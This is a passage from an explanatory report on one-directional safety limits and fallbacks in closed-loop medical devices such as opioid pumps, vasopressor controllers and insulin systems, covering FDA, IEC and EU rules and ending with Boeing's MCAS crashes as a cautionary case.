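2. If the patient has recovered, the pump resumes by itself, with a longer lockout between doses.
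3. If the patient has not recovered, the pump sounds an alarm.
4. If a reading is critically abnormal, the pump makes an emergency stop, and a doctor or nurse must review the patient before restarting it.

The pump also pauses if it receives no reading for 15 seconds. Basal-IQ, by contrast, resumes insulin delivery when it loses the signal.

Of 19 women recovering from gynaecological surgery, 14 had at least one pause and ten had an emergency stop. None had a clinically significant respiratory event. The pump may have prevented some, but the study had no comparison group to test this. Many of the pauses were probably unnecessary. In six women, the pump paused because their heart rate was below 60 while their oxygen was normal, and a heart rate that low is common in healthy people during sleep. Sng and colleagues also excluded anyone with sleep apnoea or significant lung disease, the people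 an interlock should help most.

Pajic, Mangharam and other engineers at the University of Pennsylvania studied the interlock in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (2012). They combined a detailed simulation of a patient with model checking, which searches every possible sequence of states in a simplified model for one that breaks a safety rule. In their system, an oximeter sends readings to a supervising program, which can send the pump a stop signal. The pump otherwise keeps delivering at its programmed rate, according to *physiological control systems*, a page from the university's mLab. If the network loses the stop signal, the patient therefore keeps getting the drug.

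*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a solution by Kim and colleagues in which the supervising program sends each device a list of commands for several rounds ahead. A device that loses contact works through the list and then enters a fail-safe mode, which for an opioid pump can simply be off. The simulations help find design errors of this kind, but they can't show how many patients an interlock saves, because the body's response to treatment is poorly understood, which mLab names as one of the main difficulties.

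### What false pauses cost

After a false pause on the Alaris pump, a patient in pain can't use the dose button until a nurse arrives. *Postoperative respiratory state assessment using the Integrated Pulmonary Index (IPI)*, a randomised trial in a recovery room, gives some idea of how often this could happen. It reports 337 respiratory events, mostly slow breathing, of which only 59 (18%) came with low oxygen. Nurses reported 52 interventions, mostly speaking to the patient, touching the patient or giving more oxygen. Some of the other events may have been early warnings. Even so, a pump that paused at all 337 would often have interrupted pain relief for a patient who needed only to be spoken to or touched.

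False alarms also tire staff. Pajic and colleagues note that hospital alarms are frequently irrelevant or ignored. Ignoring an alarm is less dangerous if the pump has already stopped, but it leaves the patient in pain for longer. Staff who are tired of the pauses may switch off the automatic stop.

The Philadelphia hospitals argue, on the contrary, that doctors who worry about a patient's breathing tend to prescribe too little pain relief, and that continuous monitoring gives them the confidence to treat pain properly. This is plausible and could mean less pain overall despite the pauses, but the article gives no figures on pain. In the study by Sng and colleagues, the median pain score after 24 hours was 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 on moving. At 12 hours, at least one woman had scored 10 on moving, though the pauses may not have been the cause.

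On balance, the one-directional limit suits opioids well. Untreated pain is harmful but rarely does permanent damage within an hour, whereas a patient who stops breathing can suffer brain damage within minutes.

### Why stopping norepinephrine can kill

Norepinephrine tightens the blood vessels. Doctors give it during major operations and to patients in shock, whose blood pressure is too low to supply their organs. They usually aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The drug starts and stops working quickly, which makes it easy to adjust but dangerous to interrupt, so switching it off is not a safe fallback for patients who depend on it. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a feasibility study of 12 surgical patients, a closed-loop system gave norepinephrine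 for a median of 94.6% of the operation.

Too much norepinephrine is also dangerous. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that linked targets above 70 mmHg in critically ill patients to more heart rhythm disturbances, but not to fewer deaths. In a patient bleeding from an injury, high pressure may also break up the clots that are slowing blood loss.

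Suppose a designer copied the rule from SEDASYS, so that the machine could reduce norepinephrine by itself but only a clinician could increase it. The pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If staff raise the bed by 20 centimetres without moving the sensor, it reads about 15 mmHg too high, so a true pressure of 65 mmHg looks like 80. If the machine then reduces the drug until the reading is 65, the true pressure is about 50.

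A machine that could also add the drug would make the same mistake, so the one-directional limit gives no protection here. The limit also creates a new problem, because blood pressure often rises for a minute or two when a surgeon cuts or a patient coughs. The machine could lower the dose at each rise but could not raise it again, so the dose would stay low until somebody noticed.

Sensor errors of this kind happen in practice. Sriram and colleagues cite a voluntary database of 10,518 anaesthesia incidents, 27 of which involved failures of arterial pressure equipment. In six of the 27, the sensor was at the wrong height, and in one of those six, staff missed low blood pressure and the patient had multiple organ failure. These errors are probably more common than the database shows, because staff can report only the ones they notice.

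The safe direction for drugs that lower blood pressure is often the opposite of that for drugs that raise it, because a low reading can call for less of the first and more of the second. In one US registry of patients with very high blood pressure, doctors had to stop the intravenous treatment in 6% of those with neurological emergencies because the pressure had fallen too far, and this group had 3.5 times the mortality. An automatic stop might have helped some of them.

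### Holding the dose within a band

If neither more nor less norepinephrine is safe by default, the machine needs both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a patient is stable on 10 micrograms a minute. The machine may choose any rate from 6 to 14, may change it by no more than 1 microgram each minute, and must sound an alarm to call a clinician at either limit. If the blood-pressure sensor suddenly read too high, the machine would take four minutes to cut the rate to 6, then hold it there and sound the alarm. The patient would be getting too little norepinephrine, but the infusion would not have stopped.

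An upper limit on the dose matters too, because more norepinephrine can be the wrong treatment. Sriram and colleagues tested an algorithm on two anaesthetised pigs. It kept blood pressure within 5 mmHg of the target 93.8% of the time when lowering it with clevidipine, but only 56.9% of the time when raising it with norepinephrine. The second pig had probably lost a lot of blood and needed a transfusion. The algorithm keeps raising the dose while pressure stays below target, so an upper limit with an alarm would alert someone who might find the bleeding.

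The fallback can't be to switch the pump off either. Sriram and colleagues suggest a "safe mode" with a fixed infusion rate, within set limits, and loud alarms. This resembles the preset delivery level in an example from FDA. The pump has to hold the dose, not the last blood-pressure reading. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, that reusing the last reading is acceptable only for very short gaps. If the last reading was 60 mmHg and the target is 65, a controller that kept using that reading would go on adding norepinephrine even after the pressure had recovered.

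Another option is for the machine to propose every change and a clinician to confirm it. Felippe and colleagues object that this brings back much of the delay that automation is meant to remove. Clinicians adjusting the drug by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure, and patients on norepinephrine spend about half their treatment time outside the intended range.

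### The randomised trials of closed-loop vasopressors

Norepinephrine is a vasopressor. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) found six randomised trials, with 215 patients in total, that compared automatic with manual dose adjustment.

| Patients | Closed loop / manual | Goal or main measure | Length |
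|---|---|---|---|
| After high-risk abdominal surgery (2024) | 27 / 26 | 80–90 mmHg | 2 hours |
| Severe brain injury (2024) | 6 / 12 | Within 5 mmHg of the patient's goal | 4 hours |
| After heart surgery (2022) | 20 / 17 | 65–75 mmHg | 2 hours |
| Abdominal or orthopaedic surgery (2021) | 19 / 19 | Time below 90% of normal pressure | The operation |
| Abdominal surgery (2021) | 15 / 15 | Time below 90% of normal pressure | The operation |
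| Septic shock (2008) | 19 / 20 | Time until the patient was off norepinephrine | Until then, or death |

In a pooled analysis of the first five trials, patients on the closed loop spent 34 percentage points more of the time within the target range (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). They spent 18 points less with low pressure (8 to 29), or about 22 minutes less over two hours. They also spent 10 points less with high pressure, but this difference could be due to chance. The total norepinephrine dose did not differ clearly between the groups, so the closed loop's advantage seems to have come mostly from better timing.

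The trials did not establish whether patients were healthier as a result. Patients in both groups spent about the same time in intensive care. The risk ratio for major complications was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44, so the closed loop could have prevented most of them or more than tripled them. The trials were short, and investigators chose closely supervised settings where somebody would quickly notice a failing sensor. Several investigators worked on more than one of the five trials, so it is more important that other teams repeat the result. One trial also automated fluids, so its benefit may not come from norepinephrine alone.

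A second meta-analysis from 2026, by Chiou and colleagues, pooled eight trials with 640 patients and also found better pressure control without a clear reduction in the total dose. Many of its patients were women having a caesarean, in whom a spinal anaesthetic causes a sudden drop in pressure. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues left such trials out because this drop has a different cause and is usually treated differently.

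The septic shock trial, in which a closed-loop system lowered patients' norepinephrine dose as they recovered, comes closest to testing automatic reduction. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that patients were off the drug after a median of 28.5 hours with the closed loop, compared with 57.5 hours when doctors controlled the dose. Yet the closed-loop patients did not spend more days out of intensive care in the following four weeks (a median of 3, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that chance could explain). Weaning is also much gentler than an automatic stop, because the machine can measure the patient's response to each reduction before making the next.

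### Fluid systems that wait for the clinician

Doctors also treat low blood pressure with intravenous fluid, which gives the heart more blood to pump. Nobody can quickly remove the fluid once it is given, and waiting a few minutes to give it does little harm unless the patient is bleeding heavily. Having a clinician confirm the treatment first is therefore more attractive for fluid than for norepinephrine.

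Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, sold by the US company Edwards Lifesciences, works this way. According to *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, its designers originally intended a complete closed loop. The current software predicts whether fluid would increase the volume the heart pumps with each beat and, if so, prompts the clinician to consider a dose. It then analyses the response and uses it for the next prediction. A 2025 protocol, *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention*, describes a trial comparing the software with each hospital's usual care in high-risk patients having abdominal surgery. The trial is designed to measure how patients do after the operation, which the vasopressor trials were too small to assess reliably.

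In the earlier *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, an anaesthetist screened the doses that a different system proposed. The system proposed 205 doses of 100 millilitres for 19 patients having abdominal surgery, and the anaesthetist accepted 165 (80%). The target was at least 95% acceptance in nearly every patient. Acceptance was below 95% for eight of the 19, and an independent committee stopped the study at the planned interim analysis.

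The anaesthetists rejected 40 doses, 26 of them because the measurements were unreliable, for example during an irregular heartbeat or when the surgery disturbed the monitor. They rejected the other 14 because they read the patient's condition differently from the system, and the study can't show who was right. Confirmation therefore worked mainly as a check on the sensor. Without it, each patient would have received about 210 millilitres more on average, which most adults would tolerate. Better detection of bad signals might have removed most of the disagreement without a person approving every dose.

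### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Reducing propofol is riskier during general anaesthesia than during the light sedation that SEDASYS provided, which makes general anaesthesia closer to the norepinephrine case. Too much propofol lowers blood pressure and can depress the circulation, but too little may let the patient wake during surgery, unable to move or speak to warn anyone if they have also had a muscle relaxant. A machine that could only reduce propofol would protect the circulation but make the patient more likely to wake.

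Closed-loop systems for anaesthesia therefore adjust the dose both ways. Most use the bispectral index, a number calculated from the brain's electrical activity, and usually aim to keep it between 40 and 60. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a trial in open-heart surgery with 22 patients on a closed loop and 22 under manual control. The closed loop used less propofol to put patients to sleep and caused fewer episodes of overly deep anaesthesia and less hypotension. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in 180 surgical patients at three centres that also favoured the closed loop.

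Losing the signal is a problem here too. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, a 2015 review, warns that simple controllers may become erratic when interference leaves them without a reading. It says controllers that also use a model of how the drug spreads and acts in the body are probably safer.

### Lopsided and balanced harms

A simple calculation shows when an automatic stop makes sense. Suppose a reading suggests that a patient has had too much of a drug, and let *p* be the probability that this is true. Let *O* be the harm if the patient really has had too much and the machine carries on until a person arrives. Let *U* be the harm if the machine stops needlessly and the patient goes without the drug for the same time. Stopping does less harm on average when

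*p* × *O* > (1 − *p*) × *U*, or equivalently *p* > *U* / (*U* + *O*).

If an opioid overdose is 99 times as bad as a needless pause, the pump should pause whenever the probability of an overdose is above 1%. Even a poor sensor can support that decision, so a one-directional limit is useful despite many false alarms. If the two harms are equal, the probability has to be above 50%, and a doubtful reading gives no reason to prefer stopping. The designer then needs both an upper and a lower limit, and a fallback that holds a reasonable dose until a person arrives.

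The harm from stopping either drug depends on how long a person takes to restart it. Half an hour without morphine leaves the patient in pain for that time, but the same gap in norepinephrine may be fatal. A patient might well survive even a mistaken stop of norepinephrine if an anaesthetist at the bedside restarts it within a minute. The risk of stopping insulin falls between the two, which is why stop-only insulin pumps limit how long each stop can last.

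Whether pausing an opioid pump is the safer choice can also depend on the patient. The Philadelphia hospitals attached a capnograph to every opioid pump except those used for people receiving palliative or end-of-life care. They do not explain the exception, but for a dying patient an hour of severe pain may well be worse than slow breathing, so pausing the pump could do more harm than good.

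## What regulators require of closed-loop devices

In its September 2023 guidance, FDA recommends that manufacturers limit what closed-loop devices can deliver, and leaves them to choose the limits. The guidance covers ventilators, anaesthesia machines and equipment that warms or cools patients, as well as insulin pumps and blood-pressure systems. It does not prescribe a safer direction, and a single rule for all closed-loop devices couldn't sensibly do so, because the safer direction differs between drugs.

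The guidance is not binding. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer can take another approach that meets the law. But FDA asks manufacturers to justify which recommendations apply to their device, and it decides whether the device may go on sale, so the guidance probably influences manufacturers more than its legal status suggests. FDA held a public workshop in 2015 and published a draft of the guidance in 2021. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the final version includes changes manufacturers had requested.

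### Limits on what a device may deliver

The FDA suggests five kinds of constraint and notes that not all of them suit every device. The oxygen example in the table comes from the FDA.

| Constraint | Problem it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on delivery | A false reading leads to a large overdose | The Omnipod 5 stays below 400% of its learned basal rate |
| Lower limit on delivery | The patient loses a treatment they depend on | An anaesthesia machine never gives less than 21% oxygen |
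| Limit on the total over time, counting drug that has not yet acted | Doses pile up before the first one takes effect | Control-IQ subtracts active insulin from each correction |
| Limit on the rate of change | Delivery jumps, or swings up and down | SEDASYS capped each increase in propofol |
| Limit on overshoot and undershoot | The controller pushes the patient past the target | Blood pressure reaches 75 mmHg on the way to a target of 65 |

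A device can limit its own drug delivery, but overshoot also depends on how the patient responds, so the manufacturer has to predict it by testing. FDA recommends testing under realistic worst-case conditions, and the tests can include computer simulations of patients. It expects the patient model in these simulations to differ from the one engineers used to design the controller, and often to be more detailed. A controller tested only on the model used to design it would probably look better than it is.

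The 530G's one-directional limit is an upper limit set at the patient's programmed rate. FDA allows such a limit in its guidance but doesn't ask for one. A general requirement would be a mistake, because an anaesthesia machine that could freely reduce the oxygen in its gas mixture but needed permission to increase it could suffocate the patient.

### Starting, stopping and losing the sensor

Entrance criteria are the conditions and information a device needs before automatic control can begin. On the 780G, for example, returning to automatic control requires a new finger-prick reading. Exit criteria cover the information the device gives the user as automatic control ends, so that the person taking over knows the state of both the patient and the machine.

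When a device loses its sensor and falls back to a preset level of delivery, FDA recommends that it alert the user. It should also show how much drug it gave under automatic control, the patient's recent vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, since a pump that has no record of an insulin injection may give more insulin for a high reading the injection was meant to correct.

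FDA does not say a preset level is always the right fallback, and an opioid pump can stop delivery instead. Some devices combine a preset level with a one-directional rule. For example, the Omnipod 5 gives "no more than preprogrammed basal insulin" after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an FDA document republished by Innolitics.

A fallback that relies on a person works only if that person can respond in time. FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If the instructions call for the user to notice a danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that users can do so. The same kind of testing would be useful for a limit that requires confirmation, because a patient who needs more of a drug won't get it if nobody is there to approve it.

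FDA also recommends that devices log every mode change, the number of automatic adjustments and the number of clinician interventions. These records help investigators find the cause of an accident. They could also show whether a limit is badly set. If clinicians on a ward override most automatic stops, either the threshold is too cautious or the clinicians are ignoring real danger. The manufacturer could see this pattern in the log and investigate.

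### How automation can hide a patient's decline

FDA warns that a device can keep the monitored number normal while the patient gets worse. Suppose a patient is bleeding slowly after surgery, and a closed-loop system is giving norepinephrine to hold blood pressure at 65 mmHg. As the bleeding continues, the system raises the dose from 4 micrograms a minute to 8 and then 12. The pressure stays at 65, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds. Under manual control, a nurse would have seen the pressure fall or noticed how often the dose needed to go up.

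To prevent this, FDA recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving now and how much it gave earlier, with alarms if necessary. It should also warn the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The 780G's seven-hour limit at the maximum basal rate is one example. But if the limit in the earlier example were 20 micrograms a minute, the dose could rise fivefold before a warning at the maximum sounded, so an alarm based on the trend would be more useful.

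A one-directional limit partly avoids the problem. If a person has to approve every increase, they can see from the requests that the patient needs more and more of the drug. Automatic reductions can still hide a programmed basal rate that is too high, because a stop-only insulin pump may keep glucose normal overnight by stopping many times, and the patient may not realise that the rate is wrong.

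FDA also warns about how automation affects the people supervising it. Besides showing automation bias, they may become complacent, checking less often because they don't expect errors. They may also lose track of the patient's condition, or lose the skill to make decisions the machine now makes. FDA gives no figures for how common these problems are, and says manufacturers may not be able to predict them until people use the device in realistic conditions. It suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and missed alarms during practice, so that they learn to question the machine.

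Requiring confirmation doesn't remove these risks. A clinician who approves each increase still makes some of the decisions, which should help preserve skill. But if the machine calculates the dose and the clinician almost always agrees, the clinician may get little more practice than someone watching a fully automatic system.

### How insulin controllers moved from class III to class II

The US sorts medical devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices go through a lighter process called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

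FDA approved the MiniMed 530G, whose automation can only stop insulin delivery, through the class III process. Six years later, the agency put Control-IQ, which can also add insulin, in class II. This order seems backwards if a device's class reflects how much it can do on its own.

Part of the explanation is a legal default described in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A type of device not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk, until FDA decides otherwise. Tandem asked FDA in July 2019 to classify Control-IQ, and FDA placed it in class II on 13 December. The decision created a new category, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, for software that calculates insulin doses and sends commands to a separate pump. It also let other manufacturers use the 510(k) process for equivalent software. The classification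 is now in section 862.1356 of the federal food and drug regulations.

FDA had already changed how it classified glucose sensors. According to T1D Exchange, a US diabetes organisation, older sensors were in class III, and FDA began putting sensors designed to work with other devices in class II when it authorised the Dexcom G6. With separate standards for the sensor, FDA could assess the dosing software without reviewing a whole new system each time.

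FDA's *Product Classification* database now lists stop-only software, which can only suspend and resume insulin, in class II under the same regulation as software that adds insulin. In February 2026, FDA cleared Medtronic's stop-only software and its dose-adjusting SmartGuard in a single letter, republished by Innolitics.

There is a case for treating stop-only software like software that also doses. When FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned that errors could cause low glucose or high glucose, including ketoacidosis, as MobiHealthNews reported. Stop-only software can also fail in both directions. A short mistaken stop is still usually less dangerous than a large mistaken dose. FDA can take this into account because the regulation repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA".

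### What the special controls demand

General requirements, such as reporting injuries, apply to class II devices as well as to others. Section 862.1356 adds special controls, which are binding conditions for this type of device. According to FDA, a controller that doesn't meet them falls back into class III. The manufacturer must:

- provide clinical data from the patients and situations the controller is meant for, covering each type of insulin or explaining why that isn't necessary;
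- collect further data after launch if FDA considers it necessary, to check for rare harms;
- show in a study that the intended users can operate the controller safely;
- use sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless FDA accepts another type;
- secure the connections between devices, and show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails or returns;
- make sure the controller operates safely when it receives data outside the expected range;
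- demonstrate that the final design controls every identified hazard;
- keep a record of commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections;
- agree with the makers of connected devices who will report and investigate problems;
- train users and healthcare providers;
- state in the labelling which insulins are compatible, which patients should not use the controller, and how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.

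The labelling must also advise against use in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them.

None of these controls sets a maximum dose, forbids the device from adding insulin, or defines safe treatment after a lost connection. A manufacturer could design the device to return to the programmed basal rate, use a lower fixed rate, or stop delivery after a while, if testing supports the choice. This flexibility makes sense for insulin because the right fallback depends on how long the fault lasts and whether the patient has another source of insulin.

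The record of commands and confirmations matters more when different companies make the parts. Suppose the controller sends a stop command but the pump continues to deliver insulin. An investigator can use the record to check whether the controller sent the command and whether the pump confirmed it. Without that record, each company could blame the other's product.

### The international standard and European rules

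FDA's guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for developing closed-loop medical controllers. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2007 and amended it in 2013 and 2020. IEC (2020) uses "shall" for requirements that a manufacturer must meet to claim compliance. But the standard is a recommendation to countries, and is legally binding only where national rules make it so.

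The standard covers the whole development process, from specifying the equipment to testing the finished system, and has separate clauses on alarms, logging, usability and disturbances. A disturbance is an event that changes the patient's response while the controller is running, which could be a meal for an insulin pump, or blood loss or a second drug for a blood-pressure system. IEC explains that ordinary software testing may not be enough to keep risks acceptable in all clinical conditions. Software can run exactly as written and still harm a patient who responds in a way the engineers didn't expect.

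FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard or an equivalent method, and refers them to the standard's performance measures, which include response time, settling time and steady-state deviation. In a blood-pressure system with a target of 65 mmHg, the settling time is how long the pressure takes to reach the target and stay close to it. If the pressure settles at 63, the steady-state deviation is 2 mmHg. These measures are useful for comparing controllers, but a controller can do well on all of them and still mask a patient's decline, because they measure how closely the pressure follows the target.

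Europe has adopted the same standard, including the 2020 amendment, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-1-10:2008/A2:2021* (2021). But it classifies devices differently. Rule 22 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts a treatment device in class III, the highest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. An insulin controller in class II in the US may therefore be in class III in the EU. The wording of Rule 22 makes no exception for devices that can only withhold treatment.

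### Controllers that use machine learning

A machine-learning controller learns its behaviour from data, so its engineers may be unable to explain every dose. The 2023 guidance gives no specific recommendations for such controllers, and FDA advises manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of each device with the agency. FDA still asks them to describe the model, how they trained it and how they divided the data between training and testing, and to show that the data represent the patients who will use the device.

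The international standard has a wider scope. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists neural networks and adaptive controllers among the types the standard covers. Fixed caps can also apply to any of these controllers, because separate software can reject every dose above a set maximum without understanding how a learned controller chose it. A cap protects the patient from a very large dose but not from a series of smaller mistakes within the limit.

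FDA has since addressed AI in medical devices more generally. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use. In August 2025, it issued final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer describes future changes in such a plan and, once FDA has agreed, can make them without a new application. Medtronic's February 2026 clearance included a change control plan.

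Judging by how these plans work, a plan could follow a one-directional rule that lets the manufacturer tighten a cap without further review but requires a new application to loosen it. Such a rule would suit an upper limit on insulin better than one on norepinephrine, where a tighter cap could leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure.

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a framework whose two dimensions are how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The framework has no separate dimension for whether the software gives more treatment or less.

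Software that doesn't act on its own can still be rated high risk if the consequences are serious enough. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA rates advice on adjusting basal insulin as high risk, even though a person still has to act on it. FDA also counts excessive caution as an error. A system that sent every patient to the emergency department would miss few emergencies but cause many needless visits, much as an oversensitive pump causes needless stops.

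The paper also covers AI agents, and Innolitics reports that FDA would test whether they stop for human approval before taking irreversible actions. This is close to a one-directional limit, but it depends on whether somebody can undo the action. The two rules mostly give the same result for insulin, because a pump can restart delivery but can't remove a dose it has already given. They may give different results for norepinephrine, because a clinician can switch the infusion back on but can't always undo the harm from the interruption.

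FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers prepare applications, strongly supports this, arguing that a trial tests only one version of the software on a limited group of patients. The trials of insulin pumps partly support this argument, since they were too small to measure rare events such as ketoacidosis. But monitoring finds such harm only after patients have suffered it. Accepting more uncertainty is easier to defend when a device has strict caps, because they limit the damage from errors the trials missed.

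FDA's discussion paper is not policy, and the agency's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views on how to regulate the technology, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* said in August 2026 that formal policy could be months or years away.

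A first draft may come sooner than that. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising the January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices. Both documents concern AI in devices broadly, so manufacturers of machine-learning dose controllers will probably still have to settle many details with FDA case by case.

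## Boeing's MCAS: a one-directional system that caused two crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a one-directional system on Boeing's 737 MAX, did far more harm than anything in the drug-delivery trials. The software can push the plane's nose down without the pilots' approval, but it can bring the nose up only to undo its own earlier movement. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar fault on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

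### What MCAS was for

The angle at which air meets a wing is called the angle of attack. If it is too steep, the wing stalls, losing lift, and the aircraft drops. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), their thrust could raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. Pilots normally recover from a stall by lowering the nose, so nose-down looks like the safe direction.

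The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, describes a narrower purpose for MCAS. In tight turns and near a stall, the pilot's control column felt lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2020). MCAS made it heavier by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing therefore seems to have chosen the nose-down direction to meet a handling rule, not because a needless push would be harmless.

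Lowering the nose is safe only if the aircraft has enough height to lose. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, lists angle of attack, speed and flap position among the inputs MCAS used, but not the aircraft's height. MCAS could therefore push the nose down just as far shortly after take-off as at cruising altitude.

### A sensor that read 21 degrees too high

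The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics replaced the left sensor with one that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. The crew stopped it with switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and landed safely. They reported some of the faults but did not mention using the switches. The following morning, a different crew took off with the same sensor.

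MCAS works only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. KNKT reports that when the flaps finished retracting, about two minutes after take-off, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. It went from 6.1 to 3.8 on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down. The pilots then used electric switches on the control column to bring it back to 4.7. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. It had been below 2,000 feet less than half a minute earlier.

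An alert should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. About 20% of airlines had chosen that display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

### How the movements accumulated

A crew could survive a single push. But when a pilot corrected it with the electric switches and then let go, MCAS reset. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed again. Each push started from the stabilizer's current position, and the total had no limit.

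KNKT explains that Boeing designed MCAS assuming pilots would fully reverse each push. The table shows what could happen if they didn't. The first row is from the Lion Air flight, and the others are calculated as if every later push and correction were the same size as those in the first row.

| Push | Stabilizer after the push | After the pilots' correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
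| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0 (fully nose-down) | – |

The Lion Air pilots must have corrected much more than this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts more than 20 activations in roughly six minutes. If all had been as large as the first, they would have totaled at least 46 units on a scale of about 17. The pilots kept flying by reversing most of the pushes, but each correction allowed MCAS to push again. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times.

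The pilots could also pull back on the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. But the elevator can't make up for a stabilizer that has moved too far. The committee cites simulator tests by the Indonesian investigators in which the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, as in a tight turn, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could stop MCAS permanently with the cutout switches, but first they had to work out what was wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, and a false angle-of-attack reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude.

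After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure without knowing about MCAS, because the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done so. One crew's success was weak evidence that others would manage, especially as the next crew to fly the same aircraft had crashed. The FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later.

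### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the first version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. The stabilizer has less effect at lower speeds, so it has to move further.

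The first version also activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the extra load felt in a tight turn) were high. The Indonesian investigators do not list G-force among the inputs for the version airlines received. This change may have mattered more than the fourfold increase in size. G-force is close to normal in an ordinary climb, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have activated the first version by itself.

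Boeing employees had raised both of the main dangers. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against attempts to correct it, another engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants at a meeting two days later decided against a redesign to deal with false readings. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single activation.

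That judgement relied on pilots reacting within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so it moves about 1.1 degrees if the pilot stops it after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot takes ten. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

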